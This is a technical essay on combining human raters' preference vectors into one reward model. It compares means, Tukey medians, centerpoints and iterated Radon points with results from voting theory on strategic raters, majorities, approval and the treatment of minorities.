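Careless human raters may resemble raters who answer at random, whose preference vectors are short. These vectors pull the mean towards zero but barely change its direction, so they hardly affect its rankings. Scaling every vector to length one would make carelessness more harmful, because these randomly directed vectors would become as long as everyone else's.

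The study doesn't test centerpoints, and juries of three would be poorly suited to them, because all points in a triangle have the same depth. Each response also has a correct reference score, so Acharya and colleagues can treat distance from that score as error. But a rater who prefers short answers to detailed ones isn't necessarily wrong. The results support using a robust aggregator against faulty scores, although they offer little guidance on how to reconcile different values.

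### Radon points and centerpoints in machine learning

Other researchers have used iterated Radon points to combine vectors of model weights, though not vectors from different raters. Kamp, Missura and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Parallelisation for Machine Learning*, call their method the Radon machine:

1. Divide the training data at random into (d+2)^h parts.
2. Fit a model with d weights to each part in parallel.
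3. Combine the weight vectors with a tree of Radon points that has h levels.

The method needs a measure of error that is convex in the weights. At least two of the d+2 models in a group then have errors as large as their Radon point's error or larger, so one bad model can't spoil the group. If each model is bad with probability δ, the final model is bad with probability at most

((d+2)δ)^(2^h).

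With eight features and δ = 1%, two levels reduce this probability to at most 0.01%. The bound is useful only if (d+2)δ is below one, so each separate fit must already be fairly reliable.

With 150 processors, the Radon machine was between 80 and about 700 times faster than fitting one model on a single processor, and about as accurate. Kamp and colleagues also compared it with averaging the weight vectors on five datasets, with 5 million to 32 million examples and 18 to 2,331 features. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The Radon machine scored at least 10% higher than averaging on every dataset. It was less accurate on a regression task, with an error of 13.64, against 12.57 for a single model fitted to all the data.

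The Radon machine's last step is the same calculation that would combine raters' preference vectors. But its inputs are all estimates of one target, made from random samples of the same data. Its results are therefore evidence that it handles noisy estimates better than averaging does, but not that it would do better with raters who want different things.

Abbas and colleagues used exact centerpoints to help groups of simulated robots meet at one place. Each normal robot repeatedly moved towards a centerpoint of the positions of its neighbours, some of which were hostile. In one set of simulations, 100 normal robots shared a plane with 20 hostile ones. The normal robots met whether the hostile ones stood still, oscillated or moved away to the corners.

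A smaller simulation tested the limit with 16 normal robots in two clusters and six hostile robots on each side. Each normal robot's neighbourhood contained 22 robots, including itself, six of them hostile. An older method based on approximate Tverberg partitions, which guarantees success against up to five hostile neighbours, failed to bring the clusters together. The clusters did meet when the robots used centerpoints, which guarantee success against six.

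The robots could succeed by meeting anywhere among their starting positions. In a reward model, the choice of point matters because different points among the raters' vectors produce different rankings. A direct test on raters' reward vectors is still missing. Researchers could run one by adding a known number of hostile raters to a preference dataset and counting how many of the honest raters' preferences each aggregator reverses.

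### Raters who misreport to get their way

Strategic raters misreport their preferences if that produces a model they like better. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters, whose true vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model can choose response a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or response b, with features (3/4, 0).

| Rater 1's report | Total reported reward for a | Total reported reward for b | Choice | Rater 1's true reward | Rater 2's true reward |
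|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), truthful | 1 | 3/4 | a | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, −1), untruthful | 1/2 | 3/4 | b | 3/4 | 0 |

Rater 1 cancels out rater 2's preference by pretending to dislike the second feature, and so gains a quarter of a point while rater 2 loses half a point.

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by answering untruthfully, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can produce a policy with as little as 1/k of the best policy's average reward.

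Their proof treats the choice of a policy as an election. A classic theorem in voting theory implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. The fixed voter's favourite may be worthless to everyone else, and the two fixed options may be almost worthless to everybody. This is a worst-case result, so a strategyproof method could do much better on real preferences.

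The researchers avoid this result by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to misreport. Their method, the pessimistic median, works as follows:

1. Fit a vector to each rater's comparisons and draw a region of uncertainty around it.
2. Find every coordinate-wise median that could result from picking one vector in each region.
3. Choose the policy whose worst-case reward over these medians is highest.

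The method assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the average features of the available policies fill a box, so the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. If the raters' vectors were known exactly, the model would push each feature up or down according to the sign of its median weight, which amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. A rater can't gain by misreporting in such a vote. Real features are rarely so independent. For example, adding detail usually makes an answer longer.

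The possible gain from misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/m), where m is the number of comparisons per rater, as long as those comparisons cover the available policies well. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, the average reward falls short of the best by at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/m).

With eight features and 1,500 raters, the term of the bound that depends on m falls below one only after 18 million comparisons per rater. The method may need far fewer in practice, but the bound gives little assurance for a realistic dataset. The √(d/k) term also relies on the median of the raters' weights approaching their mean as more raters join, which needn't happen if the weights are skewed.

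The Tukey median isn't strategyproof either. In *Multi-Dimensional Social Choice under Frugal Information*, Nehring and Puppe (2023) study voters who each report an ideal point, such as a preferred way to divide a budget. They show that when four voters' points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, any one voter can move the Tukey median anywhere in the triangle formed by the other three points.

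For example, suppose the four raters from earlier, with vectors (3, 12), (0, 12), (6, 0) and (12, 0), each want the combined vector to be as close as possible to their own. The Tukey median is (4, 8), about 4.1 away from rater 1's vector. If rater 1 reports (1.5, 10.5) instead, the median moves to that point, about 2.1 away from rater 1's true vector. Rater 1 gains here by reporting a more moderate position, whereas exaggeration works best against the mean.

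Nehring and Puppe argue that this kind of manipulation may be harmless. The new median is still one of the deepest points among the other three voters, so they have no reason to object on grounds of depth alone. In other cases, one voter can make the outcome slightly worse for the others, but the new point's depth is at most one voter below the maximum. To pull the outcome outside the convex hull of the other voters' points, a coalition must be at least as large as the depth of the Tukey median. With eight features and 1,500 raters, that means at least 167 people.

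These results don't carry over directly to iterated Radon reduction, which may return a shallower point. The insert-and-delete guarantee rules out this kind of takeover only by coalitions of up to 14 raters, and the layered guarantee only by up to four. The random draws make the result harder to predict, but a coalition could still shift the odds in its favour.

*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) reports that the coordinate-wise median resists strategic voting better than the geometric median, but only the geometric median is guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences among the reported vectors.

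## Would most raters accept the chosen point?

A point can lie deep among the raters' preference vectors even if few raters would accept it. Whether they would accept it depends heavily on what "accept" means. A vector could count as acceptable if no rival vector would win a large enough vote against it, if it falls within the range that most raters approve of, or if it gives most raters some minimum level of welfare. A vector can pass one of these tests and fail another.

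Suppose three equal camps of raters have the vectors (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1.73), the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2. As in the earlier example with three raters, every point in the triangle, including the corners, is an exact centerpoint with a depth of one third.

### Votes between vectors

Political scientists who treat policies as points in space usually assume Euclidean preferences, meaning that each voter prefers whichever option is nearer to their ideal point. Here the options are combined vectors, and each rater's ideal point is their own vector. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, notes that this assumption is stronger than single-peaked preferences, which only have to rise to one peak and then fall along every straight line.

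The assumption that raters prefer the closer vector is a strong one for rewards. For a rater with the vector (2, 1), the vector (4, 2) ranks every pair of responses correctly but is 2.24 away. The vector (1, 2) ranks some pairs incorrectly but is only 1.41 away, so a rater who voted by distance would choose the worse vector.

The assumption is easier to defend if raters judge a combined vector θ by how closely its leads match their own. Suppose rater i's loss is the average squared difference between the two leads over many pairs of responses. This loss equals

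(θ − θ_i)ᵀ Q (θ − θ_i),

where Q is the average of vvᵀ over the feature differences v. If all the raters care about the same pairs, they share one matrix Q, and a change of coordinates turns the loss into ordinary squared distance. Centerpoints are affine equivariant, so they stay centerpoints after the change. But if a doctor cares about medical prompts and a novelist about fiction, their matrices differ, and the following argument no longer works.

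With Euclidean preferences, at most a share 1 − β of the raters prefer any given rival w to a β-centerpoint z. The raters who don't prefer w are those in the closed halfspace on z's side of the hyperplane midway between the two points. Because that halfspace contains z, it contains at least a share β of the raters.

If z has depth exactly β, some rival wins a share 1 − β of the raters. Some closed halfspace has z on its boundary and contains only a share β of the raters. Consider a rival w just outside this halfspace, on the line through z perpendicular to the boundary. If w is close enough to z, every rater outside the halfspace is nearer to w than to z.

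The Simpson–Kramer minimax rule scores each point by the largest share of voters that any rival can win against it, and picks the points with the lowest score. By the argument above, a point's score is one minus its depth, so the rule picks exactly the Tukey medians. Nehring and Puppe note that this also holds if all voters share some other matrix Q.

A centerpoint therefore passes the voting test only if a rival needs a large supermajority to win. With eight features and 1,500 raters, a rival can win up to 1,333 votes against an exact centerpoint. The guarantees for the fast algorithms are weaker. They allow a rival up to 1,485 votes against the output of the insert-and-delete method and 1,495 against that of the layered method.

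No rule for choosing a point can guarantee more than an exact centerpoint does in the worst case. *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) describes a theorem that Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979. If a challenger needs more than a share ρ of the votes to replace the current point, then a point that no challenger can replace is guaranteed to exist, whatever the voters' ideal points, if and only if ρ is at least d/(d+1). The worst case is again voters split equally among the corners of a simplex. The theorem covers all continuous, convex preferences, including those of voters who weigh the dimensions differently, although the point that no challenger can replace need not then be a centerpoint of their ideal points.

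Crès and Ünver observe that constitutions and company charters very rarely demand majorities above 70%. Greenberg's threshold is already 75% with three features.

### Where simple majorities can lead

In the triangle, letting a simple majority replace the vector can make everyone worse off in three votes, even though the rule may seem more democratic.

| Vector | Distance from camp 1 | From camp 2 | From camp 3 | Camps that prefer it to the vector above |
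|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.58), the centre | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1 and 2 |
| (−0.4, 0.8) | 0.89 | 2.53 | 1.68 | 1 and 3 |
| (2.4, 2.4) | 3.39 | 2.43 | 1.55 | 2 and 3 |

Two thirds of the raters support each change, yet all three camps are further from the last vector than from the first. If a change needed more than two thirds, none of these changes would pass.

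This is a small case of a theorem by Richard McKelvey. In two or more dimensions, if no point can withstand every simple majority, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Someone who controls the order of the votes and knows everyone's preferences could therefore reach any result. A point that withstands every simple majority needs a depth of at least one half, which normally requires the other voters to pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. Chan and colleagues cite a test for such a point that takes about dn log n steps, so developers could run it even with many features, but it would nearly always find that no such point exists.

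Miller thinks people have exaggerated the chaos. Political scientists use the term "yolk" for the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters on either side. A majority vote can move the outcome away from the yolk's centre by at most twice its radius. The yolk shrinks as more voters are drawn at random from a single spread-out population. With several hundred voters, its radius is about a quarter of what it is in most small groups, so reaching a distant point would take many votes in a carefully chosen order.

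Clusters make the yolk larger. In one of Miller's examples, 435 voters form two clusters of 218 and 217, much like the two parties in the US House of Representatives. The yolk lies against the inner edge of the larger cluster, and moving one voter from that cluster to the other would shift the yolk to the other cluster's inner edge.

### The 64% rule

Greenberg's threshold covers every possible arrangement of raters, but a much lower one is enough if their opinions are spread around a single centre. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, proved that, under conditions on how opinions are spread, no rival can win a 64% majority against the mean voter's ideal point, whatever the number of dimensions.

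One sufficient condition is that the density of ideal points is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is a concave function. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions over convex shapes meet this condition. Two well-separated clusters do not, because the density falls between them and rises again. Some single-peaked distributions also fail because their tails are too heavy, although Caplin and Nalebuff's full condition is somewhat broader than log-concavity.

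If the raters' preference vectors follow a log-concave density, their mean has a depth of at least 1/e, or about 37%, so at most 63.2% of raters can prefer a rival point. To see where 1/e comes from, take an evenly filled triangle. A line through its mean, parallel to one side, cuts off a smaller triangle with 4/9 of the area. In d dimensions, the same cut through a cone, parallel to its base, leaves (d/(d+1))^d of the volume at the tip. This share is 39% in eight dimensions and falls towards 1/e as d grows.

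The theorem weakens the case for centerpoints because it applies to the mean, the simplest aggregator. When raters form one broad population and far outnumber the features, a 64% vote cannot overturn the mean. Nor can it overturn the Tukey median, which is at least as deep as the mean. It might overturn an arbitrary exact centerpoint, because with eight features the definition of a centerpoint only rules out majorities above eight ninths.

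The theorem also describes a whole population, and the result can be quite different for a sample of raters. With 1,500 raters and 4,096 features, some rival normally beats the mean by 1,499 votes to one, even if the population is Gaussian.

Greenberg's higher threshold therefore matters most when raters form separate camps, and how much it matters depends heavily on the number of camps. Miller's two clusters of voters are as polarized as a modern legislature, but some point still keeps every rival below 230 of the 435 votes, or 53%. Three equal camps in a plane raise that share to two thirds, and nine equal camps at the corners of an eight-dimensional simplex raise it to eight ninths. The worst case requires at least d+1 camps that pull in independent directions.

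Crès and Ünver argue that even such cases may be rare in politics, because a few ideologies tie together positions on many issues. They put one voter at each corner of a high-dimensional simplex and projected the voters onto a random low-dimensional space. As the number of issues grows, the mean almost surely becomes a point that no alternative can defeat by simple majority.

A low-rank reward model also projects raters onto a few dimensions, but its fitting procedure doesn't choose those dimensions at random. If raters form a few large camps, the procedure will tend to keep the directions that separate them, so Crès and Ünver's result gives developers little reassurance in that case.

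### Would raters approve of it?

A rater voting between two options may dislike both. With approval, each rater says which vectors are good enough. Suppose raters in the triangle approve of any vector within 1.1 of their own.

| Chosen vector | Depth | Distances from the camps | Camps that approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the triangle | 1/3 | 1.15, 1.15, 1.15 | None |
| Midpoint of a side | 1/3 | 1, 1, 1.73 | Two |
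| One camp's own vector | 1/3 | 0, 2, 2 | One |

All these points have the same depth, but the share of raters who approve of them ranges from zero to two thirds. If raters were slightly more tolerant and approved of any point within 1.2 of their own vectors, they would all approve of the centre. The depths would stay the same, because depth depends only on the raters' vectors and not on how far from those vectors raters would accept a point.

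Sufficiently tolerant raters will approve of any exact centerpoint if their approval sets are convex, because such a point lies in every convex set that contains a large enough share of the raters' vectors. With eight features, that share is more than eight ninths. In the triangle, each camp approves of only one third of the vectors, so this result doesn't apply.

For some kinds of approval, it is reasonable to assume that a rater's approval set is convex. If a rater approves of any vector that ranks ten particular pairs of responses correctly, the approval set is the intersection of ten halfspaces, which is convex. It may not be convex if the rater requires only nine of the ten. In *Voting in agreeable societies*, Berg, Norine and colleagues (2008) find convexity natural when opinions lie on a line, but are less sure about it in several dimensions.

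### When does a widely approved vector exist?

Berg and colleagues turned Helly's theorem, the result behind the existence of centerpoints, into a statement about voting. If every group of d+1 raters has a vector they all approve of, then there is a vector that all the raters approve of. With two features, checking pairs isn't enough. In the triangle, when the limit is 1.1, any two camps share an acceptable vector, but no vector is acceptable to all three.

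With one feature, agreement within every pair of raters is enough, and a weaker condition still gives a useful result. Berg and colleagues proved that if, among any m raters, some k approve of the same value, then at least a share (k − 1)/(m − 1) of all raters approve of a single value. In their example, a street has fourteen restaurants and each resident eats only at the five nearest. Any three residents make fifteen choices among fourteen restaurants, so at least two of them have a restaurant in common. The theorem, with k = 2 and m = 3, then implies that at least half of the residents eat at the same restaurant.

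With more features, they use a fractional version of Helly's theorem. If a share α of all groups of d+1 raters have a vector that the whole group approves of, some vector has the approval of at least a share

1 − (1 − α)^(1/(d+1))

of all raters. For 1,500 raters split equally between the triangle's three camps, about 78% of groups of three can agree, because only groups with a member from each camp fail. The formula guarantees approval from 39%, and the true best is 67%.

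The condition becomes very demanding as features are added. To guarantee approval from half of the raters, 87.5% of groups of three raters must be able to agree when there are two features, and 99.8% of groups of nine when there are eight.

Agreement within smaller groups may not guarantee wider agreement. Suppose the vectors lie in a plane and each rater approves only of those on one line. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at one point, every pair of raters can agree on a vector, but no vector has more than two supporters, however many raters there are.

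The guaranteed support is much larger if each approval set is a box, meaning that the rater accepts a range for each weight regardless of the other weights. Suppose there are eight features and 1,500 raters, and that among any ten raters, some nine can agree. For general convex sets, the formula of Berg and colleagues guarantees the best vector only 18 supporters, while the guarantee for boxes is 1,499. Even if we assume only that some two of any three raters can agree, *On (2,3)-agreeable Box Societies* (2009) shows that at least 1/(2d) of the raters approve of some vector, where d is the number of features. Here, that is 94 raters.

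But a box's sides have to line up with the feature axes. That could make sense if the features are qualities people can recognize, such as warmth and detail. It is hard to justify for a neural network's feature vector, whose coordinates are largely arbitrary.

If no single vector satisfies every rater, a set of several might. *Voting in agreeable societies* defines the piercing number as the smallest number of options that gives every voter at least one acceptable choice. In the triangle it is two, because the midpoint of one side satisfies two camps and a second vector can satisfy the third. *Piercing Numbers in Approval Voting* (2017) reports that 13 options are always enough in a plane if, among every four voters, some three share an acceptable option.

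Comparisons of responses show what raters prefer, but not what they would accept. Developers would have to ask raters about that as well. They could then search directly for the vector that the most raters would accept, and wouldn't need a centerpoint.

### Does it give most raters a decent outcome?

If welfare falls with distance from the chosen point, a depth guarantee does not guarantee any minimum welfare. Making the triangle a hundred times larger leaves every depth at one third but puts all three camps 115 away from the centre.

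If welfare is measured by the reward of an actual response, a β-centerpoint guarantees only that at least a share β of raters value the response as highly as the centerpoint does. In the earlier voting cycle, three equal camps have vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If developers choose the exact centerpoint (1, 0), a response with features (3, −1) gets a score of 3. The camps' rewards are 3, −1 and −2, so only one third of the raters value the response that highly. The other two thirds would prefer a response with features (0, 0), which gives everyone a reward of zero.

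With a deeper point, this argument would guarantee the floor for more raters, but usually not for much more than half of them, even with the Tukey median. Comparing rewards between raters also assumes that their vectors share a scale.

### The Tukey median when little is known

Nehring and Puppe defend the Tukey median on different grounds. They imagine an evaluator who knows each voter's ideal point but not how that voter would compare two other options. For any two points x and y, the evaluator considers every admissible belief about the voters and finds the lowest and highest expected number of votes for each point. Votes for x and votes for y add up to the number of voters, so a pessimist who compares the lowest counts reaches the same verdict as an optimist who compares the highest. Nehring and Puppe call a point that loses none of these comparisons an ex-ante Condorcet winner.

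If the evaluator knows only that preferences are convex, the result is absurd. A voter with convex preferences could favour either x or y unless their ideal point lies on the line through both, so the evaluator can count on almost no one to prefer x except the voters whose ideal point is x itself. If two of 1,500 raters share a vector, and no three of the distinct vectors lie on one line, that vector wins, even if it is far from everybody else's.

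Nehring and Puppe avoid this with four assumptions:

- Each voter's loss has the form (x − θ_i)ᵀ Q_i (x − θ_i), where the matrix Q_i describes how the voter trades one dimension against another.
- The evaluator knows every ideal point θ_i for certain.
- The evaluator's beliefs about Q_i are the same for all voters, wherever their ideal points are.
- Apart from that, the evaluator knows nothing about Q_i, so every possible matrix remains open.

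They proved that ex-ante Condorcet winners then always exist and are Tukey medians. If there is only one Tukey median, it is the winner.

The proof first shows that the evaluator can act as if all voters shared one unknown matrix Q. A voter then prefers x to y exactly when

⟨θ_i − (x + y)/2, Q(x − y)⟩ > 0,

so a hyperplane through the midpoint of x and y separates x's supporters from y's. Different matrices tilt this hyperplane, and between them they produce every angle that keeps x and y on opposite sides. The fewest votes that x can expect is therefore the smallest number of ideal points in any such halfspace containing x. When x and y are close together, this is nearly the same calculation as Tukey depth.

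The conclusion holds even if the evaluator has some doubt about the assumptions. With a continuous spread of voters, the Tukey median still wins when the evaluator mixes these beliefs, in any proportion, with the much vaguer ones that assume only convexity. Nehring and Puppe expect this to hold approximately with a finite number of voters. The 2024 version of their paper also proves that no single probability distribution can represent the evaluator's ignorance, because such a distribution would have to stay the same under every change of coordinates.

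Several points can still win under this argument. In the triangle with three equal camps, every point wins, including the centre, which no rater approves of.

### What changes when more is known

Nehring and Puppe accept that the case for the Tukey median weakens if the evaluator knows more. If all voters share a known matrix Q, their preferred measure of welfare selects the geometric median, with distances measured using Q. They choose this measure because it agrees with majority voting when all the ideal points lie on one line.

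The Tukey median and the geometric median can be far apart. If the triangle's camps have 600, 450 and 450 raters, the largest camp's vector has depth 40% and every other point has depth at most 30%, so the Tukey median is the largest camp's own vector. The geometric median is 0.84 away from it, towards the other two camps. The average rater is 1.14 from the geometric median, compared with 1.2 from the Tukey median. In a triangle a hundred times larger, the two medians would be 84 apart.

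If the ideal points have a log-concave density, the 64% rule implies that the mean and the Tukey median are fairly close. Nobody had established a similar result for the geometric median when Nehring and Puppe wrote the 2023 version of their paper.

At first sight, their argument suits reward models poorly. A preference vector is more than an ideal point, because it also gives the rater's reward for every response. If developers know which responses the system will choose between, they can calculate how much each rater would lose under any combined vector, and they have no reason to ignore this information.

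But developers don't know what people will ask in future. If raters care about average squared errors in leads, as in the voting argument above, their shared matrix Q depends on the mix of future prompts and responses. Developers who know nothing about that mix are in almost exactly the position that Nehring and Puppe describe. Most developers have logs of past prompts, so they are somewhere between that position and knowing Q.

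This defence also applies only to the Tukey median, not to an arbitrary centerpoint or to a point of depth 1/100 from iterated Radon reduction.

### Electing the deepest voter

Depth can also define ordinary voting rules. *Deepest voting on rankings* (Aubin, Rolland and colleagues, 2026) treats each ballot as a point with one coordinate per candidate. The winner is the favourite candidate of the voter at the deepest point, who may be fictional. Different measures of depth produce different rules, including Borda, Kemeny, Bucklin and plurality voting. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers covers rules based on grades, such as range voting and majority judgment.

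In the earlier example of five people ranking three colours, the average positions are 1.6 for red, 2.6 for green and 1.8 for blue, so red wins under averaging, as it does under the Borda rule. The point with the greatest Tukey depth is the ballot that three of the five people cast, which ranks blue first, so blue wins under Tukey depth.

For any fixed list of responses, each rater's scores are a linear function of the rater's preference vector. A halfspace in the space of scores corresponds to a halfspace in the space of vectors (or to the whole space), so the scores of a β-centerpoint of the raters' vectors have depth at least β among the raters' scores. The same centerpoint can therefore serve as a fairly deep voter in every possible election between responses.

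Choosing a point for a single list of responses can often give a deeper point than choosing one for all lists. With only two responses, each rater's preference reduces to the difference between their two scores, and the median difference always favours the response that a strict majority of raters prefer. But choosing separately for each pair can produce a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which a single reward vector cannot produce.

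## What happens to minorities and opposed camps?

A reward model applies the same vector to every comparison, so if it decides one comparison against a group's preference, it may decide them all that way. This is most likely when two camps have opposite preferences.

### With one feature, the larger camp wins everything

Suppose the only feature is how much a response appeals to religious faith, and 60% of raters give it a weight of 1 while 40% give it −1. A Radon point is then the median of three randomly drawn points. If a share p of the points are at 1, the median is 1 when at least two of the three draws are, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³.

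Each round applies the formula to the share left by the round before.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the majority's position | 60% | 64.8% | 71.6% | 80.3% | 89.9% | 97.2% | 99.8% |

A camp with only 51% of the raters takes longer, but it also has 99.9% of the points after 12 rounds. If the camps are exactly equal, chance decides which one wins, and the result is still never a compromise. da Fonseca and Dutta note that repeated medians of three are closely related to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's construction for computing the majority of many yes-or-no inputs.

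The exact centerpoint here is the weight 1, because with one feature a centerpoint needs a depth of at least one half, and only 1 has it. The mean, 0.2, gives smaller score gaps but ranks every pair the same way. Under either rule, every comparison goes against the same 40% of raters.

### With more features, almost any answer qualifies

If we add a second feature, warmth, that neither camp cares about, the majority's vector becomes (1, 0) and the minority's becomes (−1, 0). Any closed halfspace that contains a point between them also contains at least one of the camps, so every such point has a depth of at least 40%. With two features, an exact centerpoint needs a depth of only one third, so all of these points qualify.

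| Exact centerpoint | Depth | Who wins when the camps disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the majority's vector | 60% | The majority, every time |
| (0.2, 0), the mean | 40% | The majority, every time |
| (0, 0) | 40% | Nobody, because all responses tie |
| (−1, 0), the minority's vector | 40% | The minority, every time |

The centerpoint guarantee allows all of these. The Tukey median, which is the deepest point, is the majority's vector, but iterated Radon reduction isn't guaranteed to find it.

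With two features, each Radon point comes from four draws. If at least three of them come from one camp, the Radon point is that camp's vector. In the first round, this produces the majority's vector 47.5% of the time and the minority's 17.9% of the time. In the other 34.6% of cases, two draws come from each camp and every point between the camps is a valid Radon point, so the result depends on which solution the software returns. If the software always pairs two identical draws, each camp should win half of these ties, and the majority's share after one round is again 64.8%. If it gives both pairs equal weight, it returns the zero vector.

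Real raters' vectors are rarely identical, but tiny differences between them can arbitrarily decide which camp the result favours. Suppose the majority's two draws are (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), and the minority's are (−1, 0.03) and (−1, −0.03). The Radon point is (0.5, 0), on the majority's side. If the camps swap their small weights on warmth, the second coordinate, it becomes (−0.5, 0), on the minority's side. Repetition may smooth out such accidents, but the depth guarantee doesn't ensure that it will.

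Smaller minorities don't have even this chance. If the split is 90/10, every point except the majority's own vector has depth at most 10%, so the majority's vector is the only exact centerpoint when there are eight or fewer features.

### A minority can look exactly like an outlier

Suppose 150 of 1,500 raters strongly prefer plain text to tables. They could be blind people who use screen readers, or accounts controlled by a company that sells a plain-text product. If the vectors are the same in both cases, so are all the depths. With eight features, an exact centerpoint must match the preference of the other 1,350 raters whenever they all agree, because they make up more than eight ninths of the total. This limits the influence of hostile raters, but it also leaves a sincere group of the same size unprotected.

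Developers need information beyond the vectors to tell the two groups apart. Repeating questions can identify people who answer at random, but not a well-organized company, which would also answer consistently.

The minority's vectors may be less accurate even before they are combined. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of models that predict individual raters' answers and found that they generally did better on raters who tended to agree with others. Raters who supplied more answers weren't significantly easier to predict, so collecting more data from unusual raters may not close the gap.

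### Is the disagreement noise?

Shapira, Xiong and Singh argue in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that disagreement is "often substantive rather than noise". If it were mostly noise, overruling a minority would do little harm. Recent studies broadly support their claim but differ on what causes the disagreement.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response is most dangerous. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different but coherent approaches: one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed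 cultural context. Averaging their ratings produces a compromise that may match none of these approaches. Three psychiatrists are too few to establish how common each approach is.

Ordinary raters can also have different thresholds for the same label. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. In 43% of the disputed test posts, the raters disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. Raters also highlighted the words behind their decisions, and 73% of the pairs who gave different labels in these cases highlighted substantially overlapping words. This makes careless reading a less likely explanation, but with only three raters per post, some of the outvoted labels could still be mistakes.

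Models trained on these labels matched the majority's judgment on about 70% of disputed posts. This included a model with a separate output for each of 106 raters, because the researchers averaged the outputs to get a prediction. Keeping raters separate during training therefore did little to make the final predictions reflect minority views.

Culture explains a small part of the disagreement between raters. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) examined eight datasets of safety ratings. In six of them, a rater's cultural zone helped predict ratings even after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. But culture and demographics each reduced the unexplained variation between raters by about 5% on average. The effect was concentrated in certain items. For roughly 10% of items, raters pooled without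 regard to culture would probably label something safe that people from some cultural background consider unsafe.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found no reliable effect of any single rater trait in two datasets of harmful language. Traits mattered in combination with the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that how much identity matters depends on the task. Developers therefore can't find the minorities in a rater pool just by sorting people into demographic groups.

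Stable disagreement can come from different readings of the instructions rather than conflicting values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both raters would pass a consistency check, and their vectors could point in very different directions, but clearer instructions might remove the disagreement. Unstable disagreement isn't always random. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), 404 people faced the same choices about kidney patients in several sessions, and they changed their answers more often when they found a choice difficult.

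Survey evidence suggests that perfectly opposed camps are a stress test rather than a typical rater pool. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between responses reflecting different values, such as traditional and secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the overall distribution had a single peak near the balanced position. Part of that peak may be an artefact, because each person's score was an average over several choices, so even someone who chose at random would land near the middle.

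The survey also found that minorities' preferences can be lost before anyone combines vectors, because raters can't express a preference for a response they aren't shown. When AI models generated four responses to an everyday prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking one model for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

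### What happens when developers remove outliers?

Developers often try to clean their data by removing raters who disagree with everyone else. The review *The Consensus Trap* (2026) warns that common measures of data quality encourage this, because removing dissenters raises the agreement score.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three methods for filtering out spammers on two datasets, where known spammers made up 15% and 19% of the raters. The methods often removed sincere dissenters instead. Once they had removed more than about 5% of the raters, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine raters. On one dataset, no amount of filtering identified spammers more accurately than keeping everyone.

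The filters failed partly because they looked for erratic answers. Most spammers' answers resembled everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. A spammer who always picks the most popular answer can look more reliable than a rater who thinks carefully and disagrees with the majority.

*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a way to remove noise while keeping real disagreement, and notes that few others have attempted both. Even *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which keeps several reward functions, includes a step that prunes the ones furthest from mainstream judgments. Using a centerpoint removes no raters, so it avoids some of the damage from filtering, but a small enough minority can still lose every comparison.

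### A proportional share of comparisons

One alternative is to give each group a share of the decisions. Baharav and colleagues define individual proportionality to mean that if a share α of raters have the same vector, the final ranking should agree with them on at least a share α of comparisons. For example, if 40% of raters have the same vector, the ranking should agree with them on at least 40% of comparisons.

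When raters split into opposed camps of 70% and 30%, the arithmetic mean of their preference vectors points in exactly the majority's direction, so the minority loses every comparison.

Baharav and colleagues proved that another rule, the angular mean, always achieves proportionality in the long run if the distribution of responses is spherically symmetric, meaning that feature differences are equally likely to point in any direction. The angular mean is the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the raters' vectors. The proof has three steps:

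1. Under spherical symmetry, two vectors separated by an angle ω disagree on a share ω/180° of comparisons.
2. A group with share α therefore gets its due if the chosen direction is within (1 − α) × 180° of its vector.
3. If the angular mean were further away than that, moving around the sphere to a point on the other side of the group's vector would reduce the sum of squared angles. This contradicts the definition of the angular mean.

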